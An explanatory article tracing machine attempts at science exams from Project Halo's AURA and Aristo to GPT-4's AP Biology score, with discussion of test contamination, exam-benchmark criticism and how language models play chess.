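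Before anyone asks this, a biologist has read in the textbook that eukaryotic cells have a true nucleus. On the screen, the biologist draws a box for the eukaryotic cell, draws another for the nucleus, and connects them with the relation "has part". The biologist also marks the nucleus as sufficient, meaning that any cell with a nucleus must be eukaryotic. AURA converts the drawing into a rule:

if c is a cell, n is a nucleus, and c has part n, then c is a eukaryotic cell

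The questioner then has to rewrite the exam question in simplified English, leaving out the microscope because it is irrelevant. AURA cannot handle multiple choice, so the questioner turns the four options into four yes-or-no questions about a cell with those three parts. The first is "Is it true that the cell is a Eukaryotic Cell?"

AURA translates this into logic by giving each object a label:

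- c1 is a cell, w1 is a cell wall, n1 is a nucleus, and v1 is a vacuole.
- c1 has part w1, c1 has part n1, and c1 has part v1.
- To be proved: c1 is a eukaryotic cell.

AURA ignores the word "central", which its knowledge base has no information about. The inference engine then finds the biologist's rule and replaces c with c1 and n with n1. Every condition holds, so the answer is yes. Finally, AURA explains its answer in rudimentary English. For a question about cell division, it explained that the crossing-over of DNA was "a subevent of the prophase-i".

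Gunning and colleagues work through only the first option, but the best answer is probably "plant cell", since the wall and the large vacuole both suggest a plant. A plant cell is also eukaryotic, so with the right rules AURA could answer yes to both questions. A person would still have to know that an exam expects the more specific answer.

### The alien and the rock

Rewriting the questions was a substantial part of taking the exam. Mark Greaves, who ran Project Halo, gave another example in Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. An alien drops a rock from a 100-foot wall, and the student must calculate how long it takes to land. Greaves said that the machine could not answer this directly because the mention of an alien would confuse it.

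The physics was within AURA's reach. Its entry for free fall included the equation

h = ut + ½gt²

where h is the distance fallen, u the starting speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The wall is about 30.5 meters high, u is 0 and g is 9.8 meters per second squared, so t is √(2 × 30.5 / 9.8), or about 2.5 seconds. Someone had to remove the alien and state that the rock started at rest. A student does this without noticing, and it takes some understanding of how the world works.

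Sometimes the rewriting changed the question. One chemistry question asked which two molecules must always be present in the products when a hydrocarbon burns. The version for AURA just asked for the products of the reaction.

### How well AURA did

The developers carried out an intermediate evaluation in 2006 and revised the system. In 2008 Greaves told Xconomy that the first experiment had involved 12 students and the next would involve 20 or 30. He said the goal was to get 75% of AP questions right.

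The final evaluation took place in 2008 and 2009. Vulcan hired an outside company, BBN Technologies, to run it. Experienced AP teachers wrote new questions, and other AP teachers marked the answers. These are the results for knowledge bases built by scientists who had worked closely with AURA's developers:

| Subject | Pages encoded | Share of AP syllabus | Known questions | New questions suited to AURA | All new questions |
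|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 23% | 76% | 71% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 11% | 73% | 44% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 15% | 79% | 70% | 36% |

The last column is the best guide to how AURA would have done on an exam, though it covers only a small part of each course. The scientists could test their work on the known questions as they worked. The chemistry score fell from 73% on those questions to 18% on the new ones, partly because the chemist had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the known questions. Some of the new chemistry questions also required representing procedures, which AURA could not do.

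Biology was the most promising subject. A newly trained biologist's knowledge base answered 21% of the selected new questions after 120 hours of work and 60% after 300 hours. Three biologists in India, trained by people from outside the development team, then worked together on the same 44 pages. Their knowledge base answered 75% of all the new questions, compared with 47% for the one in the table. That score reached the figure Greaves had named, but it covered less than a quarter of the course.

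Gunning and colleagues gave reasons to interpret such scores cautiously. The questioners knew the correct answers and could tell when a rewritten question had worked, so the results are an upper limit on what ordinary users would achieve. AURA could not read diagrams, so people had to describe them to it. Its developers had also focused so heavily on AP questions that the system might be good at little else.

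Vulcan planned to encode a whole biology textbook and put the knowledge base inside an electronic edition. This led to Inquire, a biology textbook that could answer students' questions. This seems a sensible use for a system that needed so much help with exam questions, because the student would still take the exam.

### Allen and Greaves on brittleness

In October 2011 Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. The essay was a response to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by about 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans combined. Allen and Greaves thought this might happen one day but expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

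Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough without much better software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow the study of the brain, because each discovery about a natural system tends to reveal more that needs explaining.

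They also thought that AI systems were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly on anything their builders had not prepared them for. Fookeer's *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?* quotes their examples. A program that plays excellent chess cannot use that skill in other games. Even the best diagnostic programs, which held a vast amount of medical detail, could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

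Project Halo had given them plenty of experience of this. A knowledge-based system can use only what people have entered and what follows from it, so a medical one would probably lack facts about tightropes. AURA could combine its rules in ways its authors had not planned, which made it more flexible than a list of stored answers, but someone still had to anticipate every kind of fact it would need.

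Allen and Greaves blamed the order in which researchers worked. Children, they pointed out, first learn about the world in general and then add specialized knowledge (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). AI researchers had usually built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and tried to combine them into something more general, mostly without success. They acknowledged that Watson, the IBM system that had won *Jeopardy!* earlier in 2011, suggested this approach might still have promise.

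The Halo pilot doesn't fit this explanation well. Cycorp had started with general knowledge and added chemistry, yet its system came last. The test was small, and Cycorp's engineers had little time to connect the two kinds of knowledge, but the result suggests that general knowledge doesn't help much if a system cannot find and use the relevant part. Writing all that general knowledge down by hand was also extremely slow.

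Kurzweil replied a week later that a complexity brake might slow individual research programs without slowing the field. He was right that progress did not depend on any one program. The next system Allen funded to take science exams relied heavily on methods other researchers had developed for language in general.

### Aristo and the eighth-grade exam

Allen had also founded the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, which launched the Aristo project in 2014. The project's researchers included Peter Clark, who had worked on both the Halo pilot and AURA. They started with easier exams, the New York Regents science tests for schoolchildren, but Aristo had to answer the questions exactly as written.

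Aristo at first scored well below 50% on multiple-choice questions for fourth graders. In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam. By 2019 Aristo had reached 91.6% on eighth-grade questions, or 109 correct out of 119, as Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. On twelfth-grade questions it scored over 83%.

Aristo combined eight programs, called solvers, that each tried to answer every question independently. One of the simplest searched a large collection of text for a sentence that resembled the question combined with one of its answer choices. Another used rules about how an increase in one quantity affects another. By 2019, most of Aristo's success came from two solvers based on language models: BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019.

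One of the exam's questions was about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. For each possible answer, the solver retrieved related sentences and gave them to the language model along with the question and that answer. The model scored each answer, and the solver chose the highest-scoring one, which here should be that the particles move faster. The solver did this without anyone having to write a rule about iron or translate the question into logic.

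The models had first learned from large amounts of general text, and the researchers then trained them on reading-comprehension questions and finally on science questions, including about 4,000 from school exams. This is roughly the order that Allen and Greaves had recommended, though learning to fill in missing words is very different from how a child learns about the world. The training on science questions made Aristo a specialist in this kind of test.

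### What Aristo left out

The 91.6% applied only to multiple-choice questions without diagrams. On the eighth-grade exam, these were a minority:

| Type of question | Approximate share of questions | Aristo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no diagram | 25% | 91.6% |
| Multiple choice, with diagram | 25% | Not attempted |
| Written answer, no diagram | 5% | Not attempted |
| Written answer, with diagram | 45% | Not attempted |

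Aristo therefore answered about 23% of the exam's questions correctly. New York's standard for eighth graders also gave laboratory work about 40% of the weight. Clark and colleagues stated these restrictions and said that full science required substantially more, but the "A" in their title makes sense only if one ignores most of the exam.

Within those limits, the result was reliable. Aristo averaged 93.3% on three more recent eighth-grade exams that were not in its data. A version that saw only the possible answers scored 38% across all the test sets, compared with about 25% for guessing. The wording of the answers therefore contained some clues, but far too few to explain the high scores.

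The researchers also tried to fool Aristo by adding four wrong answers to each question that the system was likely to pick. Even after further training on such questions, its scores fell by about 10%, which is probably more than a student who had mastered the material would lose.

Aristo could respond to changes in meaning. One question asked how a city could encourage people to save energy, and Aristo correctly chose lower bus and subway fares over lower gasoline prices. When the researchers changed both options from lower prices to higher ones, it switched to gasoline. Without special training, it handled the word "not" correctly 94% of the time in artificial tests. Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo was doing some form of reasoning, though probably differently from a person.

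Aristo was much worse at counting. In one question, Daniel picked up a football, dropped it and got the milk, and Aristo had to choose how many objects he was holding. It answered only 6% of such questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it slightly favored the answer "three", which was rarely right. In another case, it chose 365 days as the time the Moon takes to go around the Earth, from options of 7, 30, 90 and 365, even though it had found several sentences that gave the time as about 27.3 days.

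A child who scored above 90% on the exam could almost certainly count the objects in Daniel's hands, so exam writers have no reason to ask. Before Aristo's success, Ernest Davis had criticized standardized tests for rarely checking abilities that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as simple counting, reasoning about time, and recognizing an impossible situation.

Clark and colleagues examined 30 of the mistakes made by Aristo's strongest solver. In 17 of them, the solver had found no sentence that supported the correct answer. For example, it could not identify how an eagle differs from a pelican, because no sentence compared them and it didn't look up each bird separately. In another eight, the answer depended mainly on understanding the question itself. One of these questions described a student who gives different amounts of garlic to samples of a fungus and measures their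 growth. Aristo chose the growth when asked for the independent variable, which is what the student deliberately changes. This weakness was especially worrying for AP Biology, which has many questions about experiments.

Half the marks in the Halo pilot were for explanations, but Aristo only had to answer multiple-choice questions. Clark and colleagues thought a machine that fully understood a textbook should also be able to write answers, explain them, design an experiment and learn from an expert who corrected its mistakes. In 2019 they considered these tasks largely beyond existing technology but said solutions might come sooner than expected.

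## 2020 to 2023: a language model passes the AP Biology exam

Aristo's language models had needed extra training on science questions. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable settings that could attempt exam questions without that extra training. Users could write a few solved examples, add a new question and let the model continue the text.

### Biology scores before the challenge

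*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test GPT-3 on 57 subjects. The test, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions that students collected from free online sources. The high-school biology section covers topics such as natural selection, heredity and the cell cycle. Its questions are probably close to AP level, since the high-school psychology questions resemble those on the AP Psychology exam. The model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of coming next in the text, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

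GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Three smaller versions did no better than guessing. People hired online without regard to expertise got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%. One of GPT-3's most confident mistakes was about the number of chromosomes in a human body cell. It gave a probability of 97.5% to 23, which is the number of pairs, when the right answer is 46. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that many of its confident errors were correct answers to slightly different questions.

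Two models from DeepMind soon did much better. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher in December 2021, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla the following March. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper about a later model, lists their MMLU scores by subject:

| High-school subject | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 48.0% | 71.3% | 80.3% |
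| Psychology | 61.0% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Physics | 28.0% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| Mathematics | 28.0% | 23.7% | 31.9% |

These figures include lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, then

share known = (score − 25) / 75

Under this crude assumption, GPT-3 could answer 31% of the biology questions without guessing, Gopher 62% and Chinchilla 74%. In mathematics, even Chinchilla could answer only about 9% without guessing.

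Professional forecasters expected slower progress. In 2021, they predicted that the best average MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, but Chinchilla reached 67.6% more than a year before then.

When Gates guessed in mid-2022 that AP Biology would take OpenAI two or three years, published results already showed Chinchilla answering four in five of MMLU's high-school biology questions. His guess was probably out of date for the multiple-choice half of the exam. The written half was harder to predict, because MMLU has no written answers or diagrams. Gates was also judging by what OpenAI had shown him, and Chinchilla belonged to a competitor that had not released it.

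Gates also had a more basic reason for doubt. In his interview with Konrad, *Bill Gates On Advising OpenAI, Microsoft*, he recalled telling OpenAI that its models would need an explicit representation of knowledge and some form of symbolic logic, which is roughly what Project Halo had tried to write by hand. OpenAI's leaders convinced him that new abilities emerged as the models got larger.

### The challenge and the demonstration

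Gates described the episode in his March 2023 essay and again in *Sal Khan*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates, featuring the founder of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons. Gates had been meeting with OpenAI's team since 2016. He told Khan that in June 2022 the team kept showing him a model he considered "kind of an idiot savant" and not very practical. He said he would ignore it until it could get a 5 on the AP Biology exam, and thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria.

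The essay adds the condition that the model be able to answer questions "it hasn't been specifically trained for". Gates wanted evidence of critical thinking, and in a passage quoted by Thurrott he says he chose biology because the exam is "more than a simple regurgitation of scientific facts".

In late August, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, told Gates they had something to show him. About thirty people gathered at his house in early September. OpenAI's team gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right. It then answered six open-ended questions, the same number as on the real exam. An outside expert gave the test a 5, according to the part of the essay that OODA Loop reproduces.

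Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He called the model the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he had first seen in 1980.

Other accounts differ slightly. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* places the challenge at a dinner where Gates said he doubted that large language models could work. A blog's summary of the article puts the demonstration five months later, but Gates's dates are about three months apart. He may have raised the idea more than once, since he remembers several meetings. The newspaper also says that a "Ms. Voss" graded the multiple-choice answers. She was probably Chelsea Voss, whom OpenAI credits with running evaluations of GPT-4. It matters little that an employee graded these answers, since doing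 so requires no judgment. The scores for the written answers depended much more on the outside expert, whom Gates does not name.

### OpenAI's request to Khan Academy

Khan told Gates that OpenAI had contacted him when it was a couple of weeks from a first trained version of its new model. OpenAI wanted the model to be good at AP Biology and asked whether it could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions "to either evaluate or train". When Khan asked what his organization would get in return, OpenAI suggested early access to the model.

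In an interview with Masters of Scale, Khan dates this approach to the summer of 2022, five or six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If he is right, it came before the demonstration at Gates's house. Toppo (2025) reports that OpenAI needed Khan Academy's help "training it to pass" the exam, and that Gates had made better performance a condition of more funding. Gates himself mentions only his attention, not funding. Toppo writes that Khan Academy got access to the model in the fall.

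How well the model met Gates's condition depends on whether OpenAI used the library for evaluation or training. If OpenAI used it only to measure progress, the model met the condition easily. If OpenAI trained the model on the library and then tested it on different questions, the model met the condition only in a weak sense, because OpenAI had prepared it for this particular exam. If some of the test questions were in the library, the result could partly reflect memorization. None of these accounts establishes which of these happened, identifies the 60 questions, or explains how anyone checked that the model had not seen them.

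Gates wanted to know whether OpenAI had built something with wider uses, and passing the exam would be weaker evidence of that if the model had practiced for it. A student could fairly practice with Khan Academy's questions, and this would weaken the evidence less because the student's other abilities are not in doubt.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI released the model as GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on AP Biology and more than 30 other tests, and says the company "did no specific training for these exams". The AP Biology results come from versions of the model from February and March 2023, so this was a separate test from the one Gates saw.

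The multiple-choice questions came from recent, publicly available official exams or from commercial study books. For most subjects, OpenAI obtained two exams, adjusted its method on one and ran the other once for the final score. The prompt began with several solved questions, each with an explanation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for the new question before choosing a letter, so its choice could depend on that explanation.

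For the written half of the exam, OpenAI ran the model once on each of the 2022 AP questions. People first described any pictures and diagrams in words, as they had done for AURA. Outside contractors graded essays in subjects such as history and English, but OpenAI graded the biology answers itself, following the official scoring guidelines.

GPT-4 got 96.67% on the multiple-choice section, which is 58 out of 60. Its 85.29% on the written section corresponds to 29 of the 34 available points. Since the two halves have equal weight, its overall mark was about 91%. OpenAI converted the results to an AP score with a calculator from a public study website, and GPT-4 received a 5. Here are some of its scores, with the corresponding percentiles among human test-takers:

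| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AP Biology | 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP Psychology | 5 (83rd–100th) | 5 (83rd–100th) |
| AP Chemistry | 4 (71st–88th) | 2 (22nd–46th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 (43rd–59th) | 1 (0–7th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 (about 90th) | 213/400 (about 10th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, 2020 | 87/150 (99th–100th) | 43/150 (31st–33rd) |
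| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 30/150 (6th–12th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) |

The percentile ranges for AP exams are wide because many students share each score.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had already scored a 4 in biology, so the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was smaller on the exam Gates chose than on several others. If Gates had asked for a 5 in chemistry or calculus, the GPT-4 of March 2023 would have missed the target, and in English literature it would have fallen far short. Gates was looking for critical thinking, but biology was one of the subjects in which language models were already strong.

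OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice questions to the base model, the version that had not yet been trained further to answer requests. It got 59 of 60 in biology, one more than the finished model, and averaged 73.7% across all the exams, against the finished model's 74.0%. Practice on exam questions during the further training is therefore unlikely to explain the published biology score. The original training data could still have included exam material. For mathematics, OpenAI deliberately added practice problems from two standard tests to that data. It reported no similar addition for biology, but it did not disclose how it built the training data.

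### The contamination check

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. To check for it, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question and from the training data, then picked three random strings of 50 characters from the question. If any of these strings appeared in the training data, OpenAI marked the question as contaminated. It then calculated a second score that excluded all the contaminated questions.

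The check flagged one of the 60 biology multiple-choice questions and none of the six written ones. Without the flagged question, GPT-4's multiple-choice score was 57 out of 59, almost the same as before. In AP English Literature, the check flagged 92% of the exam, perhaps because such exams quote published poems and novels. Across all the exams, leaving out the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

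OpenAI acknowledged that the method misses copies with small differences. How many it misses depends on where the differences are. Suppose a question has 300 characters and the training data contains a copy with one changed character near the middle. There are 251 possible strings of 50 characters, and 50 of them include the changed one. The copy escapes only if all three random strings include it, and the probability of this is

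(50/251)³ ≈ 0.8%

With three changes spread well apart, the probability of a miss rises to (150/251)³, or about 21%. With five evenly spaced changes, it is about 99%. The check would therefore catch most copies with a single altered number but almost certainly miss a reworded question. It would also miss a textbook passage that explained the answer in different words, though a student could learn from such a passage too.

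The 2022 written questions provide better evidence against memorization. Nearly all of GPT-4's training data dated from September 2021 or earlier, before students took that exam. OpenAI said the data included a small amount of newer material, and it did not check the data from the final stage of training. Still, memorized answers seem unlikely to account for most of the 29 points.

### The objections to exams as benchmarks

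In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 AI Snake Oil essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized both the contamination check and the use of human exams. They called the check "superficial and sloppy" and recommended comparing questions by meaning instead, which software can do by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. They admitted that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

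Their evidence of memorization came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The programmer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the easy problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the dates made no difference, a model that solved ten of these twenty problems would have about a 1 in 185,000 chance of solving exactly the ten older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it could supply a link to the contest the problem came from.

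This shows that GPT-4 had memorized some test material, but not that it had memorized the biology exam. OpenAI's published Codeforces results used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. But a model that seems able to program can turn out to be much worse on new problems, so a high score needs other evidence to support it. In a comment reproduced by Normal Tech, one reader doubted that OpenAI could have found a full set of recent AP Biology questions for the demonstration, because the College Board releases few of its multiple-choice questions.

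Their other objection would apply even to questions that no model had seen. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and professional exams tend to emphasize subject knowledge because practical skills are harder to test. Language models are particularly good at retaining such knowledge. A model that has seen many similar questions can also manage with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that exam scores are very weak evidence of how a model would handle real work, and suggested studying professionals who use AI in their jobs. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about benchmarks in general.

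Gates had not claimed that the model could replace a biologist, so some of this criticism does not apply to his test. But he chose the exam as a sign of critical thinking, and the point about shallow reasoning is directly relevant to that choice.

### Fresh questions, explanations and breadth

Testing a model on questions that became public only after its training is one way to address the charge of memorization. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) used exams for medical specialists that a Polish medical body published in April 2023. The study tested two versions of GPT-4, and the older version's training data ended in September 2021. The newer version's data ran to December 2023, so it might have seen the exams, though this was fairly unlikely because the answer keys were in separate compressed files that did not repeat the questions.

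In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 an exam from their own university. It scored 24 out of 40, about the same as the average student and 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5. The graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so the score is only an estimate of what it would have received under blind grading. GPT-4 could evidently do more than repeat memorized answers, but an average mark in one course is much less impressive than the top scores OpenAI reported.

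Khan was impressed by the model's explanations. OpenAI's team showed him an AP Biology question, and he and the model both chose C. When he asked why, the model explained, and it could also explain why the other answers were wrong. He then asked for ten more questions like it, and all ten were pretty good. A stored answer key could not have produced the explanations or the new questions. Explanations had been the weak point of the systems in the Halo pilot.

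GPT-4's written biology answers were good by the standard of the AP exam, where students get credit for correct explanations, however they came up with them. But a good explanation doesn't establish how a model arrived at its answer, since the model may have learned what such explanations usually look like.

Critics also noticed that small changes in wording could alter a model's answers. Mitchell found that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, failed a business-school question after changes that would not fool a person. A reader of the essay tried the same prompt on GPT-4 several times and got the right answer every time. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had added reworded questions to the training data, but neither reader had access to that data to check.

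GPT-4's breadth is probably the best evidence that its success did not depend on a trick specific to one exam. It did well on exams in biology, law, economics and history, and OpenAI says it did not train the model for any of them. By contrast, each team in the Halo pilot had covered only part of one subject.

But the breadth of the results also supports the argument by Sühr and colleagues that exam scores mean something different for a model than for a student. GPT-4 placed in the top 1% on the biology olympiad semifinal, yet it got only 5 of 25 questions right on the AMC 10, no better than guessing among five options. A student who did that well in biology would very rarely do so badly in school mathematics.

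### A narrow task and a broad system

The AP Biology exam was a narrow milestone because a candidate only has to answer written questions on one school subject for three hours. The exam does not require running an experiment, remembering last week's mistakes, or deciding what is worth investigating. GPT-4 could do much more than the exam tested, including writing computer programs, translating, and suggesting what to say to a worried father.

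Deep Blue proved that a narrow system can play championship chess. Because GPT-4 was a broad system, its score did not show whether a narrow one could do as well on AP Biology. No specialized program had earned a 5 on the whole exam, and AURA could not read the questions as written. AP Biology may therefore require more breadth than chess, at least in understanding ordinary written English.

This breadth was still far from the full range of human abilities. Microsoft researchers argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had "a form of general intelligence". An essay in Communications of the ACM objected that outside scientists could not test this claim without access to the training data. The exam result could not settle whether GPT-4 had general intelligence, and GPT-4 had documented failures on some tasks much easier than AP Biology.

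Popular Science's *A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 will be 'teaching' thousands of kids* reported that Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor based on GPT-4, repeatedly got multiplication and division wrong and sometimes accepted students' incorrect answers. According to Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids*, OpenAI had already fixed one source of mathematical errors during development, when it found badly labeled mathematics in the training data. Khan's team greatly improved the model's mathematics by having it write out its reasoning, hidden from the student, before it judged the student's work.

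GPT-4 also stated falsehoods confidently. In a test question about a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose the surname Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but OpenAI still warned users to take great care where mistakes could have serious consequences. The final stage of training had made the model worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right. GPT-4 also did not learn from experience, so correcting a mistake in one conversation would not prevent it in the next.

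Gates's favorite example of the model's failures was Sudoku, a puzzle in which each digit restricts where the others can go. When he pointed out that a solution was wrong, the model replied that it must have mistyped. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and cannot go back to change it, as a person can by erasing a few digits after reaching a contradiction. This may be why such puzzles were hard for models of that period, which did little planning before they answered.

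Much smaller models have since become good at school science. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27b, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as GPT-3, answered 96% of the benchmark's high-school questions correctly on the first try. The best models in the comparison scored 98%, so questions at this level are now of little use for telling them apart.

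## 2023 to 2026: how exam-passing language models play chess

GPT-4, which earned a 5 on the AP Biology exam, played chess very badly. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested it on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 19.5% of them and answered another 18.3% with an illegal move. On a public leaderboard of full games, GPT-4 is rated almost 400 points below a program that picks legal moves at random, largely because a second illegal move loses the game. A student with the same biology score could probably beat the random program after an afternoon learning the rules.

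### The odd result of 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a cheap model related to the one behind the first ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it played decent chess. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player, though 16% of its games contained an illegal move. GPT-4 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 played much worse.

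The leaderboard, which ties its ratings to those of the chess website Lichess, shows the same gap. It rates GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643 and the chat version at −500. (Ratings can be negative because only the differences between them matter.) On the first attempt, 99.6% of the instruct model's moves were legal, compared with 47.8% of the chat version's. In early December 2026, the instruct model was still the leaderboard's best among models that answer without reasoning at length first.

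One explanation is that OpenAI's training data contained many good chess games. OpenAI researchers disclosed in December 2023 that GPT-4's data included game records, filtered to players rated 1800 or higher. A model that predicts the next move in such records has to learn something about which moves good players make. But this can't be the full explanation, since GPT-4 itself played badly.

Another is the format of the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues whatever text it receives, so users could give it an unfinished game record, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and let it write the next move. This is very close to what it did in training. A chat model receives the record inside a request and has to reply to it. In late 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that GPT-4o, a chat model, played much better if it wrote out the whole game so far before adding its move.

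Some people suspected that the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant damages its chess. That may be partly true, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also had further training to follow instructions. Dynomight's result suggests that chat models keep at least some of the ability but that an ordinary request doesn't bring it out. Only OpenAI could have properly separated these explanations, by testing the same model before and after each stage of training.

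### Playing against random moves

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Chess* that reports of surprisingly good play often relied on a few models and idealized prompts. They tested more than 50 models in a setting closer to how people use them. At each turn, the model could request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid responses in a row or took more than ten exchanges to choose a move. Games stopped after 100 moves by each side.

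The opponent chose its moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black, with these results:

| Model | Won | Drew | Lost by checkmate | Lost by failing to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3, low effort | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 3.3% | 90% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0% | 24.4% |
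| Average of 29 other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model with an "effort" setting that controls how much working it does.

GPT-4o's 27 draws are perhaps the strangest result. It followed the instructions and kept choosing legal moves, usually until the game reached the limit, but it almost never won. Its opponent moved at random and constantly gave away pieces, so winning took little more than capturing them and then cornering the king.

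Kolasani and colleagues then played the better models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They estimated o3's rating at low effort as 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average player is rated about 611 and Magnus Carlsen 2839. The model scored 71.9% against a version of Dragon rated 750, but 3% against one rated 1375. In a September 2025 update to *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin wrote that newer models such as GPT-5 could play reasonable chess and even beat an average Chess.com player.

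Many of the failures had little to do with chess. Of the invalid responses, 62% were requests the software could not interpret and 38% were illegal moves. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro propose moves, and used GPT-4.1-mini, which follows instructions well, to turn the proposals into valid responses. Every game then ran to its natural end and the win rate rose sharply, which suggests that the two models' earlier low scores had understated their ability.

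Small changes in the setup also mattered. These are scores against the random player, counting a draw as half a win:

| Setup | o4-mini, low effort | Grok 3 Mini, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board and legal moves supplied in the prompt | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board in standard chess notation | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| The same notation, but no list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |

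With 30 games per score, the standard error is up to about nine percentage points, so luck could explain the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain o4-mini's improvement from 73% to 97%. Drawing the board with symbols instead of letters would hardly affect the play of someone who was good at chess.

### Keeping track of the board

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, point out that a model trained only on lists of moves must learn both to work out where the pieces are and to choose a good move. Deep Blue didn't have to work out where the pieces were because its chips stored the board.

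Suppose a game begins as follows, with each move written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches:

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 d7d6 f1b5

It is Black's turn. Moving the knight from g8 to f6 is one of the commonest moves in chess openings, so a model that continues with familiar text might well choose it. To see that it is illegal, the model has to work through several steps:

- White's last move put a bishop on b5.
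- From there, the bishop's diagonal runs through c6 and d7 to Black's king on e8.
- The square c6 is empty, and so is d7, because Black's pawn left it a move earlier.
- The king is therefore in check, and a knight on f6 would not block the bishop.

Only six moves are legal in this position. A player looking at a board sees immediately that the king is in check and that d7 is empty, but neither fact is written in the text.

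A model given the current position doesn't have to reconstruct it from earlier moves, but it still has to read it. The usual notation describes the board row by row, with a letter for each piece and a number for each run of empty squares, so the model has to count along a row to find what is on a given square. When it considers future moves, it also has to track how they would change the board, because the notation describes only the current position.

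Even rare illegal moves add up over a game. If each move has probability p of being legal, independently of the others, the chance of making 40 legal moves in a row is p^40. GPT-4's legal-move rate on the leaderboard was 86.9%, which gives a chance of about 0.4%. At a rate of 99.5% the chance is 82%, and at 99.8% it is 92%.

Assuming that errors are independent makes the models look better than they are, since errors cluster in unfamiliar positions. *chessLLM*, a small model trained only on chess, made legal moves 99.2% of the time when it played itself, but it forfeited 24 of 60 games against Stockfish by making an illegal move. Its developer attributes this to Stockfish's moves leading to positions unlike those in the training data.

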